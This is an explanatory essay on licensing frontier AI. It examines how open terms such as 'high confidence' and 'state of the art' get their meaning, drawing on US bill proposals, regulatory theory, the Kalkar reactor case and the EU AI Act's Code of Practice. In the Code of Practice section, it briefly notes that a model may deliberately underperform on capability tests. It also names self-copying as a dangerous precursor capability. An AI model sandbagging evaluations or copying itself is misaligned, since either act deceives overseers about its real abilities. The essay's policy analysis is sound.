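# Licensing criteria with undefined terms: how expert groups give meaning to "high confidence" and "state of the art"

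## What a licence criterion is and why some of its terms have no definition

A licence criterion is a condition that an applicant must meet before an authority permits an activity. Airliners, new medicines and nuclear reactors go through this kind of licensing. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI executives have proposed the same for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Some criteria are exact, but others depend on an open term, a word or phrase such as "high confidence" or "state of the art" whose meaning the law leaves for someone to settle later. The task often goes to an expert body, which is a panel, committee or working group whose members are chosen for their knowledge.

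Under licensing, an activity is illegal until an authority finds that the applicant has met the criteria. The law usually allows the activity first and deals with any harm afterwards. A shop, for example, may sell a new chair without asking anyone, and is responsible if it later collapses. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for licensing frontier AI, calls the strict form of licensing "approval regulation", in which a firm cannot market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until experiments have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so if the evidence is thin or mixed, the authority refuses the licence without having to show that the product is dangerous.

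*Certified Safe* recounts the disaster that led American drug law to this arrangement. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested the liquid for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress passed a law that made firms submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug, though it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to turn one down. Amendments in 1962 extended that to 180 days and required clinical trials of whether the drug works. Massengill had checked its drug before selling it, but the drug did not have to meet a criterion that people outside the firm had chosen and would apply.

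### Principles, rules and numbers

Requirements differ in how much they leave to judgement. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, illustrate this with driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, a requirement specific enough to check with little judgement, or with a camera. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, a requirement stated as a general aim. Drivers know in advance what the rule allows, but to follow the principle they have to judge what speed is reasonable in the conditions, and someone else decides afterwards whether they judged well.

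Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they draft it, whereas the people who must comply with a principle decide what it requires when they act on it. The regulator then checks, case by case, whether their actions were consistent with the principle's aim. In licensing, the authority also interprets the principle before the applicant can act, and the applicant's interpretation has no effect unless the authority accepts it.

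Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from principles to rules, and their AI examples are closer together on it than they first appear. Their example of a principle is "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and their example of a rule is that developers must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. An inspector can easily check that an evaluation took place. But "dangerous" is about as open to interpretation as "safe", and a developer that ran one weak test could say it had complied.

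Technical standards and metrics are more detailed than principles and rules. A technical standard is a published document, usually from a standards body, that sets out how to do or measure something. A metric is a measured quantity with a pass mark that stands in for an open term. The Australian radiation regulator, ARPANSA, uses a general phrase together with technical documents. Its *Regulatory Guide* for applicants who want a licence to use a radiation source advises them to consider "international best practice" where it is relevant. Because the phrase could mean a great deal or very little, ARPANSA publishes information on what it covers, with links to international codes and standards. Separately, it lists codes and standards for each kind of source, and these become conditions of the licence if the application succeeds.

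That advice is guidance, a general statement to all applicants of what an open term requires. A determination is a finding on whether one applicant or system meets the criterion. ARPANSA's *Submission Guide* says that licence holders who want approval for a change must set out their submission as claims, arguments and evidence. In the claim, the holder states what it has done or will do, and in the argument it explains why that matters for safety. The agency's chief executive then approves or refuses the change. AI researchers have borrowed a similar format, the "safety case", from other hazardous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

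Guidance and determination can overlap. When a manufacturer proposes a new aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the firm work out tests on prototypes together, from load-bearing trials on the ground to flights in a wide range of conditions. *Certified Safe* adapts this to AI. While a model is still in training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model alone, and the developer would plan a set of experiments for each requirement. Such a list is more specific than guidance, but it is written before the regulator can make a determination.

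### The example clause

An invented criterion will serve to show each step. It concerns an AI model whose developer wants to release it:

> An applicant receives a licence if it shows with *high confidence* that the model gives no *substantial* help toward a mass-casualty weapon, and protects the model with *state of the art* safeguards.

The italicised terms are undefined, each in a different way. No set of tests can cover every question a user might put to a model, so the evidence always leaves some doubt. "High confidence" limits that doubt without specifying how much is acceptable. It might refer to a probability, a run of passed tests, or the agreement of a panel.

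"Substantial" describes how much the model helps, and judging that requires a comparison, because even a chemistry textbook gives some help toward a chemical weapon. Before an experiment can measure this, somebody has to decide whether to compare the model with a textbook, a search engine or the other models already on sale, and whether the person asking is a novice or a trained chemist.

Whether a safeguard is "state of the art", a phrase the EU's AI Act also uses, depends on what the rest of the field has built or could build. A filter that meets this criterion in spring may therefore fail it in autumn, even if the filter hasn't changed.

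The criterion also doesn't specify how sure the authority must be that the safeguards hold, because "with high confidence" applies only to the first half of the sentence. It is unclear, too, whether "the model" gives substantial help if it would help a weapon builder with its safeguards off but refuses with them on. A developer would say it doesn't, but a regulator worried that thieves might copy the model and remove the safeguards would say it does. "Mass-casualty weapon" is also imprecise, though a legislature could fix this by listing the weapons it means.

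The legislature chose not to define the terms in this clause, so their meaning is left to the licensing agency, an expert body that advises it, the applicant (who proposes a reading in the safety case) and, if someone sues, a court. Timing matters almost as much as who decides. If the agency publishes guidance early, a developer can design the model to satisfy it, but if the meaning first appears in the determination, the developer has already paid for the training run. The evidence needed also differs from term to term. For some, an experiment could compare people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it without. "State of the art" calls for a survey of what other companies do, which those companies may not want to disclose. For "high confidence", the agency needs to know how reliable the tests are, chiefly how often a model that passed has gone on to do harm.

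Such terms have no definition because nobody can yet write one. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges for a licensing scheme. One is drafting requirements that are specific, demonstrable and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready for release, and another is designing reliable experiments to test each requirement. A legislature that wants a licence before that work is finished has to use a general phrase instead of a list of requirements.

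### Proposals with open terms

The example clause is close to language proposed to the US Congress. One source is Gladstone AI, a company that the State Department commissioned to write a plan for advanced AI. Work began in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT (VentureBeat, *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*), and the company consulted more than 200 people. The resulting plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), carries a notice that its views are not those of the State Department. Its fourth part proposes that Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with powers to make rules and issue licences.

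The phrase "with high confidence" comes from a guide for Congress that the company based on the plan. In announcing the guide, Gladstone AI (2024) called it backward to train powerful models first and evaluate them afterwards. It said developers should instead demonstrate a model's safety and security with high confidence "before development begins". This is much harder to meet than the example clause, because there is no model to test at that point. The applicant could offer only a forecast, perhaps from smaller models or the planned design. The announcement gives no number or procedure for the phrase, and the company also urged Congress to address the limitations of current evaluations.

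Harris and colleagues gave an example of how to set the size of model that would need a licence. They started from a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch to match the current state of the art. Their illustrative rules aimed for 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, under worst-case assumptions. They expected regulators to choose their own thresholds and revise them according to how much warning the government's contingency planners need. Regulators can therefore see what the threshold is for, but no similar explanation accompanies "high confidence". The plan's summary proposes an interagency task force to oversee interim safeguards, calls for regularly reviewed standards, and asks subject-matter experts to vet the recommendations themselves, but it doesn't assign the interpretation of licence terms to any particular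 expert group.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, put the same idea into a model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which it presented as corresponding to the fourth part of the Gladstone plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024). The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers of concern. The lowest tier covers systems without capabilities "likely to pose major security risks". That term is open, but the bill gives a temporary metric for it, under which any system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) would count as low-concern.

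The higher tiers rely on judgement instead of numbers. A developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the deployment. Officials would score each application against rubrics. One deployment rubric covers evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", roughly that it reliably behaves as its developers intend, under plausible conditions. Another factor is the applicant's reputation. A randomly chosen panel of three "AI judges", helped by private technical evaluators, would have 60 days to decide. An unsuccessful applicant could go to an appeal board and then to the courts. The bill doesn't define "extremely high-concern" systems. The new agency would have 12 months to write a definition and 30 months to set the requirements for deployment.

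Mowshowitz supported much of the bill but disliked the scoring, arguing that a company could spend heavily on a system, collect as many points as it could and still not know what would be enough to get a licence. Officials could also use the reputation factor to shut out newcomers or people they disliked. Mowshowitz wanted more of the items to be hard requirements, but acknowledged that a determined company will game fixed requirements, and that rules strict enough to prevent this would burden everyone else.

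The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) kept the permits but would have independent private auditors first certify that "sufficient safeguards" exist to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A federal office would then review the audit, as the Center for AI Policy explained when it published the bill, and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. In the 2024 version, outside evaluators only assisted the government's panel. "Sufficient" is no more precise than "robustly aligned", so the auditors would have to use about as much judgement as the panel would have.

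Neither bill became law. The Center wrote them as templates for legislators. In 2025 its executive director, Green-Lowe, warned that it would close within 30 days unless it found new donors, and it has since closed. A post-mortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blames hiring mistakes and funders who favour research over advocacy. Congress has not created Gladstone's agency either. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Washington was still searching for a federal approach to frontier AI in June 2026. By then the government had begun to intervene in the release of particular models without a licensing statute. The executive order behind these interventions also contains an open term, "trusted partners". A fellow's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that this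 title has no established criteria.

The most open criterion comes from a petition. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a Statement on Superintelligence, which concerns AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement, published in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work safely and keep the result under control, and "strong public buy-in".

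Like a licence criterion, this is a prohibition with conditions for lifting it, but there is no applicant and no authority to decide whether the conditions are met. Nobody has said which scientists count or how many of them make a broad consensus. Gladstone and the Center for AI Policy would have had officials or auditors judge whether a system is safe, whereas the Statement makes agreement among scientists itself the condition. A survey could measure that agreement, but the scientists could still be wrong about safety.

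Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since proposed a treaty to impose such a ban, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the point at which monthly checks began in the Center for AI Policy's first bill, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because, they concede, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The ban would last until the critical problems of alignment are solved, potentially decades, and someone would have to judge when that had happened. They add that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

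## Why lawmakers leave terms open, and what it costs

Ignorance is one reason to leave a term open, and cost is another. Even a legislature that knew how to write a precise rule might not find it worth the trouble. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave an economic account of this choice. (Legal theorists, Kaplow among them, call a principle a "standard", hence the title.)

Lawmakers work out what a rule requires once, when they draft it, but courts, officials and legal advisers have to work out what a principle requires in each case. Rules therefore cost more to write than principles but less to apply, and the better choice depends on how often the law will be used. Millions of people drive on motorways, so it is worth studying speed once and putting up signs. A rule for a situation that will arise only twice is probably a waste of money.

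### The break-even point

The rule becomes the cheaper choice once the number of cases passes n, where:

> n = (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the principle) ÷ (cost per case under the principle − cost per case under the rule)

Suppose an agency would spend $10 million on experiments and consultation to turn the word "substantial" in the example clause into a rule, but only $1 million to adopt it as a principle. All figures here are invented. Under the principle, experts argue each application from scratch, which costs $1 million. Under the rule, staff check test results against a list, which costs $0.1 million. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $0.9 million per application, so after 10 applications both approaches have cost $11 million. After 40, the rule has cost $14 million and the principle $41 million.

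That calculation assumes that the rule stays correct. In a fast-moving field it goes out of date, and the agency has to pay to revise it, whereas "substantial" can stay in the statute unchanged. Over five years, with a revision at the start of each year after the first, the break-even point moves a long way:

| Cost of each yearly revision | Total cost of writing and revising the rule | Break-even over five years | Average per year |
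|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | 10 applications | 2 |
| $5 million | $30 million | about 32 applications | about 6 |
| $10 million (a full rewrite) | $50 million | about 54 applications | about 11 |

Whether frontier AI developers would submit enough applications depends on which of them need a licence. Sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to adopt policies for managing dangerous capabilities. If each of them applied once a year, the rule would be cheaper on these figures even with a full rewrite every year. If five applied, it would be cheaper only if each revision cost less than about $3.4 million. So the small number of developers is a weaker argument for open terms than it looks, unless revision is expensive.

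The agency might also leave an outdated rule in place. Suppose each year the rule's mistakes (passing dangerous models and refusing safe ones) add another $0.3 million to the average cost of an application. The rule then saves $0.9 million per application in the first year, $0.6 million in the second, $0.3 million in the third and nothing in the fourth. From the fifth year, it costs more to use than the principle. With fewer than five applications a year, the agency never recovers the extra $9 million it spent on writing the rule.

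For a licence about mass-casualty weapons, mistaken decisions matter far more than administration. One model that helped someone kill thousands of people would outweigh every figure above, so the agency should mainly care about which approach leads to better decisions. Kaplow separates the question of when a law gets its content from the question of how detailed that content is. A rule can run to hundreds of pages, although critics often call rules crude because they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. A hurried official can also apply a principle crudely.

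The cost per case under a principle can also fall. If the agency publishes its reasons for each decision, later applicants don't have to pay to argue points that earlier cases settled. The open term then gradually becomes something like a rule, without new legislation.

### How specific a requirement should be

Kaplow's comparison works best when lawmakers could write the rule if they chose to commit the resources. Schuett and colleagues wrote their framework for frontier AI, where lawmakers may be unable to write the rule. It has one set of questions about the upper limit on how specific a requirement should be, and another about who should supply the detail.

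Specific rules make sense when people understand the risk, including how it leads to harm, and know what behaviour would reduce it. Otherwise a rule can burden companies without making anyone safer. The need for legal certainty also usually favours rules, because companies want to know what the law requires before they make long-term investments, although a long list of technical requirements can be harder to follow than a clear principle. A company whose interests match the public's will probably interpret a principle sensibly, but if its interests diverge, the law should be more specific or the regulator should watch it closely.

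For frontier AI these considerations conflict. Poor understanding of the risks is a reason for principles, but developers profit from releasing models quickly, which is a reason for rules. Schuett and colleagues would resolve this by starting mostly with principles but having regulators and third parties oversee how developers apply them. They would also urgently build up regulators' capacity, and they expect the requirements to become more specific over time.

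A legislature, a regulator or a standards body can supply the detail. Schuett and colleagues would give the job to whoever has the expertise and information, can update the text quickly and has incentives in line with the law's purpose. They also ask whether the body one level up can oversee the work and take it back. A standards body may know more than a legislature, but its members can take a long time to agree, and industry may dominate it. The choice has legal weight in the European Union, where a company that follows certain technical standards is presumed to have complied with the law.

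Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine safety practices the British government listed in 2023. One is for developers to report information about their models and any safety incidents. They concluded that this requirement should be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. Regulators also have long experience of collecting information, so they could write the details themselves.

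Schuett and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about testing models for dangerous capabilities. In a survey they cite, 98 per cent of 51 experts on AI safety and governance agreed that leading developers should run such tests, but experts agree much less on how to run them. The main difficulty is elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model has but doesn't readily show, for instance by giving it tools or further training. The best techniques differ between models, and the developer's own staff usually know them best. Schuett and colleagues would therefore keep the requirement general even in technical standards. But a developer who elicits poorly makes its model look safer than it is, so general wording only works if outsiders can check the tests.

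They would also word any duty to have a "responsible capability scaling" policy in general terms. In such a policy, a developer names the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards and promises to pause if it can't put those safeguards in place. Experts disagreed widely about which safeguards were adequate for which capabilities, so a law that set them would probably have been wrong. For the same reason, the example clause should leave "substantial" open for now, while a separate rule could specify exactly which test results applicants must hand over.

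Requirements don't always become more specific with time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began with detailed requirements for reactors, but these did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and critics thought them too burdensome. From the 1990s the commission moved toward principles. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference from AI: the American military developed nuclear technology first, so early regulators knew more about it than industry did.

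### The assumptions behind starting with principles

The advice to start with principles depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects them may prefer more rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty.

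The assumption about risks still holds at the end of 2026. Models have improved so much since 2024 that many tests from that year reveal little about current models. Safety practices, however, are no longer as new. Several developers have had written scaling policies since 2023 or 2024, so a law could now require particular parts of them, though methods for testing and controlling models remain unreliable.

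The argument for leaving terms open rests on the assumptions that developers know their own models best and that competition gives them reasons to release early. Open terms therefore leave much of the interpretation to developers, who gain most from a lenient reading. Regulators have to make up for this by supervising them closely, so the argument depends heavily on what regulators can do.

Governments can change that by hiring experts and demanding information. Britain set up a state institute to study frontier AI in 2023, and by mid-2026 the American government had begun to intervene in the release of particular models. This gives officials some power over developers, but they may still not know what to test. The need for expertise also weakens the claim that regulators can judge practices they couldn't write rules for, because telling whether a developer elicited a model's abilities properly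 takes much of the knowledge needed to write a good rule. Judging is still easier in one respect, because it concerns one model, while a rule would have to fit all of them.

The last assumption, that developers can handle uncertainty, is more realistic for a large company with a legal department and enough money to survive a delay than for a start-up, which one refused licence could put out of business.

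### The case against open terms

A company that must satisfy an open term can't be sure what to build. Julia Black (2008), a law professor at the London School of Economics, calls this "interpretive risk" in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, meaning the danger that a firm settles on a reading that the regulator then rejects. The paper draws mainly on Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was then moving toward principles, such as a duty to treat customers fairly, though its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Black describes seven paradoxes in this approach, and in most of them a supposed advantage can turn into its opposite.

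The compliance paradox is the most relevant to licensing. Principles are supposed to let firms comply in their own way, but firms that can't predict what the regulator will accept often behave as cautiously as they would under detailed rules. They also become more alike. The FSA's campaign on fair treatment brought a lot of business to consultants, who spread similar systems from firm to firm. Black reported anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive compliance models. Small firms are likely to be at a disadvantage, since they have less revenue to pay for the same advice.

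Vague words can also acquire precise meanings that outsiders don't know, which Black calls the interpretive paradox. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, did not specify what proportion of its shares a company had to offer the public. In practice the exchange expected at least 10 per cent. The advisers in that market knew this, but in a less close-knit industry a newcomer might learn of such a minimum only when its application failed.

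More explanation doesn't necessarily help. The FSA explained fair treatment in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each new one for signs of change. Managers liked principles for their plain language, but lawyers found them hard to advise on. Lawyers rely on settled methods of interpretation, while regulators reason from a principle's purpose and don't always feel bound by their earlier decisions.

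A principle needs enforcement to be credible, but if the regulator punishes every mistake, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. A cautious regulator, on the other hand, may wait too long to act. British firms sold unsuitable personal pensions for years before the Securities and Investments Board, then the regulator, made them review the sales. The board relied on broad suitability requirements, and critics accused it of applying them retrospectively. It had enough political support to go ahead, but another regulator might not have. A licensing agency can't wait for years in the same way, because it must decide before a model is released. But it may find it hard to refuse a model after approving several similar ones.

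Black's other paradoxes concern the people and relationships that principles depend on. Principles give compliance departments a larger role but can overload them, and research suggested that these departments were the least developed part of financial firms' internal controls. Principles can encourage an ethical culture, but they also lead firms to treat compliance as a risk calculation, which can stifle that culture. They can build trust between firms and regulators, but they only work if some trust already exists, and companies competing to release the most powerful model may not offer much.

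Critics also worry that bold firms will exploit the uncertainty that cautious firms avoid. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's argument that negotiation works best with firms that are well informed and willing to comply, while clear rules work better with firms that are neither. A frontier developer that wants a lenient reading is very well informed but unwilling to comply, so it fits neither description. It can argue over vague terms and can also design a model to stay just inside an exact limit.

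A case from finance shows why regulators nevertheless want principles. Five traders in Citigroup's London office wrote a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen the strategy. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took back £9.96 million in profits under two principles alone, which required firms to act with due care and manage their risks properly.

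Such cases did not save the approach's reputation. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, wrote that it had "taken a severe battering" in the financial crisis, though detailed rules had hardly done better. Black's 2008 paper had already argued that many of the paradoxes also arise under detailed rules, and recommended a mixture. Rules give firms certainty where regulators know what they want, and principles cover the gaps that clever firms find between the rules. The FSA also offered to confirm guidance written by industry groups. A firm could cite its compliance with that guidance in its defence, but the FSA would not punish a firm merely for departing from it. An AI agency could do the same, which would give cautious developers a safe route and let others try something better.

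### Bans that define AI by its outcome

Some lawyers argue that an open term fails completely when it defines a forbidden technology by the disaster it might cause. Campaigners sometimes propose, for example, to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Such a ban can only be enforced before the extinction happens, so an authority would need a way to recognise dangerous systems in advance, and the phrase doesn't provide one. The law would have to name precursors, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without help.

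Vague terms are riskier in a ban on advanced AI than in the law of murder. Courts routinely interpret vague words to distinguish murder from manslaughter, but society survives a wrong verdict, and the threat of prison keeps most people well away from the legal line. A ban on advanced AI might instead resemble product-safety law, with fines that a rich company could treat as a business expense. Multinationals already arrange their affairs to stay just within tax law while defeating its purpose. A government can tolerate widespread tax avoidance, but a ban on extinction-level AI has to work every time. Criminal penalties would deter companies more, though courts also expect criminal law to be more precise.

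Nuclear controls use measurable quantities. International inspectors work with "significant quantities", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and many countries restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. The treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed would similarly limit the computation used to train AI. But while physicists can calculate roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, nobody can calculate how much computation a dangerous AI needs, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. A limit chosen today could therefore ban harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

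The tax example also supports the opposite conclusion. Companies avoid tax by studying precise rules. A broad principle lets an authority act when a company follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, as the FSA did with Citigroup.

A licence avoids part of the problem because the applicant bears the burden of proof. The example clause names an outcome, substantial help toward a mass-casualty weapon, but the agency can apply it before an attack happens. Developers would still need to know what evidence is enough. The agency could publish a list of precursors and tests as guidance while the statute kept the broader wording. The agency could then still refuse a model that passed every listed test but was dangerous in an unexpected way.

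## What "state of the art" can mean

The second half of the example clause requires an applicant to protect its model with "state of the art" safeguards. A developer could take this to mean the safeguards most competent firms already use (common practice), the best safeguards anyone has shown to work (proven best), or the best safeguards scientists know of, even if nobody has built them (scientific frontier). German law has a separate term for each.

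"Generally recognised rules of technology" corresponds to common practice. Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* traces the phrase to building law, where it described the dominant opinion among experts. A technique qualifies once it has proven itself in practice and most experts accept it, even if a better one is on sale. Published technical standards, such as those of the German institute DIN, count as recognised rules unless someone shows otherwise.

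"State of the art" is more demanding and corresponds roughly to proven best. Germany's emissions statute, unusually, defines the term as advanced processes whose development indicates that they are suitable in practice for limiting emissions, and it gives special weight to comparable processes that have already worked in operation. "State of science and technology" is the strictest formula. It covers the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not the technique is feasible and available, and so corresponds to the scientific frontier.

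A technique can pass through all of these categories as it ages. It begins as a research result, becomes state of the art around the time it reaches the market, and becomes a recognised rule as it spreads. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, found the same basic types of formula in Austrian, Swiss and EU law as in German law.

### The Kalkar reactor

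Germany's Federal Constitutional Court compared the formulas in a case about the SNR-300, a prototype fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. Fast breeders produce plutonium as they run. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have it revoked. A local court rejected the claim. The appeal court thought parliament had a duty to set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

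Germany's Atomic Energy Act required licence applicants to take every precaution against damage that was necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", but it didn't list the precautions. The German Constitutional Court upheld this wording in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) after comparing the work that it and two other standards create for officials. To apply generally recognised rules, an agency only has to find out what most practitioners think, but their opinion lags behind the technology. "State of the art" avoids the lag because a technique doesn't need general recognition or practical confirmation, but officials then have the harder job of establishing and weighing the technical facts themselves. The Atomic Energy Act went further by also referring to scientific knowledge.

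The court describes "state of the art" a little more loosely than the emissions statute, which requires practical suitability. The two descriptions are compatible if a convincing trial, without years of routine use, is enough to show suitability.

The judges preferred an open term because fixed numbers would have tied safety to what people knew when parliament wrote them. Rigid rules, if anyone could write them at all, would hold back both technical development and the protection of the public. Under the open wording, the applicant's duty grows as knowledge grows, which the court called "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The court accepted some legal uncertainty, at least where parliament would otherwise have to adopt impractical rules or none. It also thought the executive better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. Much of the argument depends on those adjustments,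 since a vague rule gives the public no extra protection if the agency never updates its interpretation.

The German Constitutional Court held that, even under the strictest formula, authorities could license a reactor without being completely certain that it would cause no future damage. The chance of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the potential consequences, the lower it had to be. The court gave no figure for this residual risk and left the executive to decide how much was acceptable.

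### One applicant, three results

In this invented case, an applicant under the example clause has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons and added a filter that checks each message separately. Nearly every competent developer does the same. Two rivals also monitor whole conversations, which catches people who split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. In trials by outside testers, 20 of every 1,000 attacks got past the ordinary filter, but only 4 got past the conversation monitor. A university group has also found a way to prove mathematically that a model cannot give certain instructions, however someone words the request. The method works only on tiny models, and nobody has built a version for a large one.

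| Safeguards | Common practice | Proven best | Scientific frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and message filter (the applicant) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The same, plus a conversation monitor | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The same, plus a mathematical proof | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The applicant gets its licence if the agency takes "state of the art" to mean common practice, but has to build a conversation monitor and apply again if the agency takes it to mean the proven best. The applicant might also dispute the trials, perhaps because the rivals chose the testers or because the monitor had been running for only a month. The agency would then have to decide how much proof is enough.

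If "state of the art" means the scientific frontier, no developer of a large model could get a licence until someone made the proof work at that size. The clause would amount to a moratorium of unknown length. A legislature might want that, but a phrase that most engineers associate with good current products would be an odd way to impose it.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

EU law applies the phrase to the testing of AI models, while the example clause applies it to their safeguards. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Separate duties to mitigate systemic risks and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity don't contain the phrase. The European Commission has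 also used "state-of-the-art" for the most advanced models themselves, so in EU documents it can describe the source of the danger as well as the response. Providers don't need approval before release, so the Act is not a licensing law, but the Commission can later have a model restricted or withdrawn.

The glossary in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by a group of independent experts chaired by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at the time. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice like this one to show that they comply. Those who don't must show it in another adequate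 way.

This rules out reading "state of the art" as common practice, since a method has to go beyond what providers already accept. The term could still mean either the proven best or the scientific frontier, because the forefront of research includes methods that nobody has tried on a large model.

The Code requires signatories to match or exceed the state of the art in these parts of their work:

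- the framework document that describes how they manage systemic risks
- model evaluations, including elicitation
- modelling how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity
- testing whether safeguards work, including against people trying to break them

The safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough under attack. A signatory can use best practice, the state of the art or something newer, as long as it is suitable and necessary for the purpose. But a recital (an introductory statement that guides interpretation) adds that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art.

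Under an exception in the same recital, a signatory may use a less advanced method if that method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A weak model's failure on a simple chemistry quiz may not be conclusive, because a model can also fail when testers prompt it badly or when it deliberately underperforms. Ruling out those explanations may require the state-of-the-art methods that the developer hoped to avoid. The measures on evaluation and risk modelling also use the phrase "at least state-of-the-art" but don't repeat the exception, so it is unclear how far a developer could rely on it there.

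A different shortcut, which may be more useful, lets a signatory skip outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. The benchmarks can be lightweight, but they too must be at least state of the art.

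The Code would give the invented applicant more flexibility than the example clause. The applicant could keep its ordinary message filter if good enough tests showed that the remaining risk was acceptable, perhaps because the model contains little information about weapons. Under the example clause, the filter would have to be state of the art even then.

### Who decides what qualifies

The Code leaves the first interpretation to the developer. The developer must keep a justification for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. They argue that acceptance by providers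 shouldn't be enough, and that scholars, civil society and independent experts should be able to test a claim, for example by reproducing the results.

They propose that a measure should be available, proportionate and verifiable. A measure is available if providers could feasibly adopt it. This excludes the mathematical proof in the example and brings their interpretation of "state of the art" close to the proven best.

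Whether the definition should include proportionality is more debatable. Schmitz treats the state of the art as an objective fact, independent of what a particular firm can afford, though a law may separately excuse a firm from excessive costs. Eder and colleagues weigh effectiveness against burden within the definition, while allowing for more demanding measures where risks are high or uncertain. If the conversation monitor doubled the cost of running a model, it would still be state of the art on Schmitz's approach, and an applicant without one would have to admit the gap and argue for an exemption. If the definition includes cost, the monitor might never qualify, and the applicant would have nothing to explain. Schmitz's approach is safer for a licence about mass-casualty weapons because applicants have to state any compromise openly.

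The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same proposal, recommends that the AI Office issue guidance and keep a register of measures that currently qualify as state of the art. The Office could consult the Act's Scientific Panel on disputed claims and restrict access to sensitive details.

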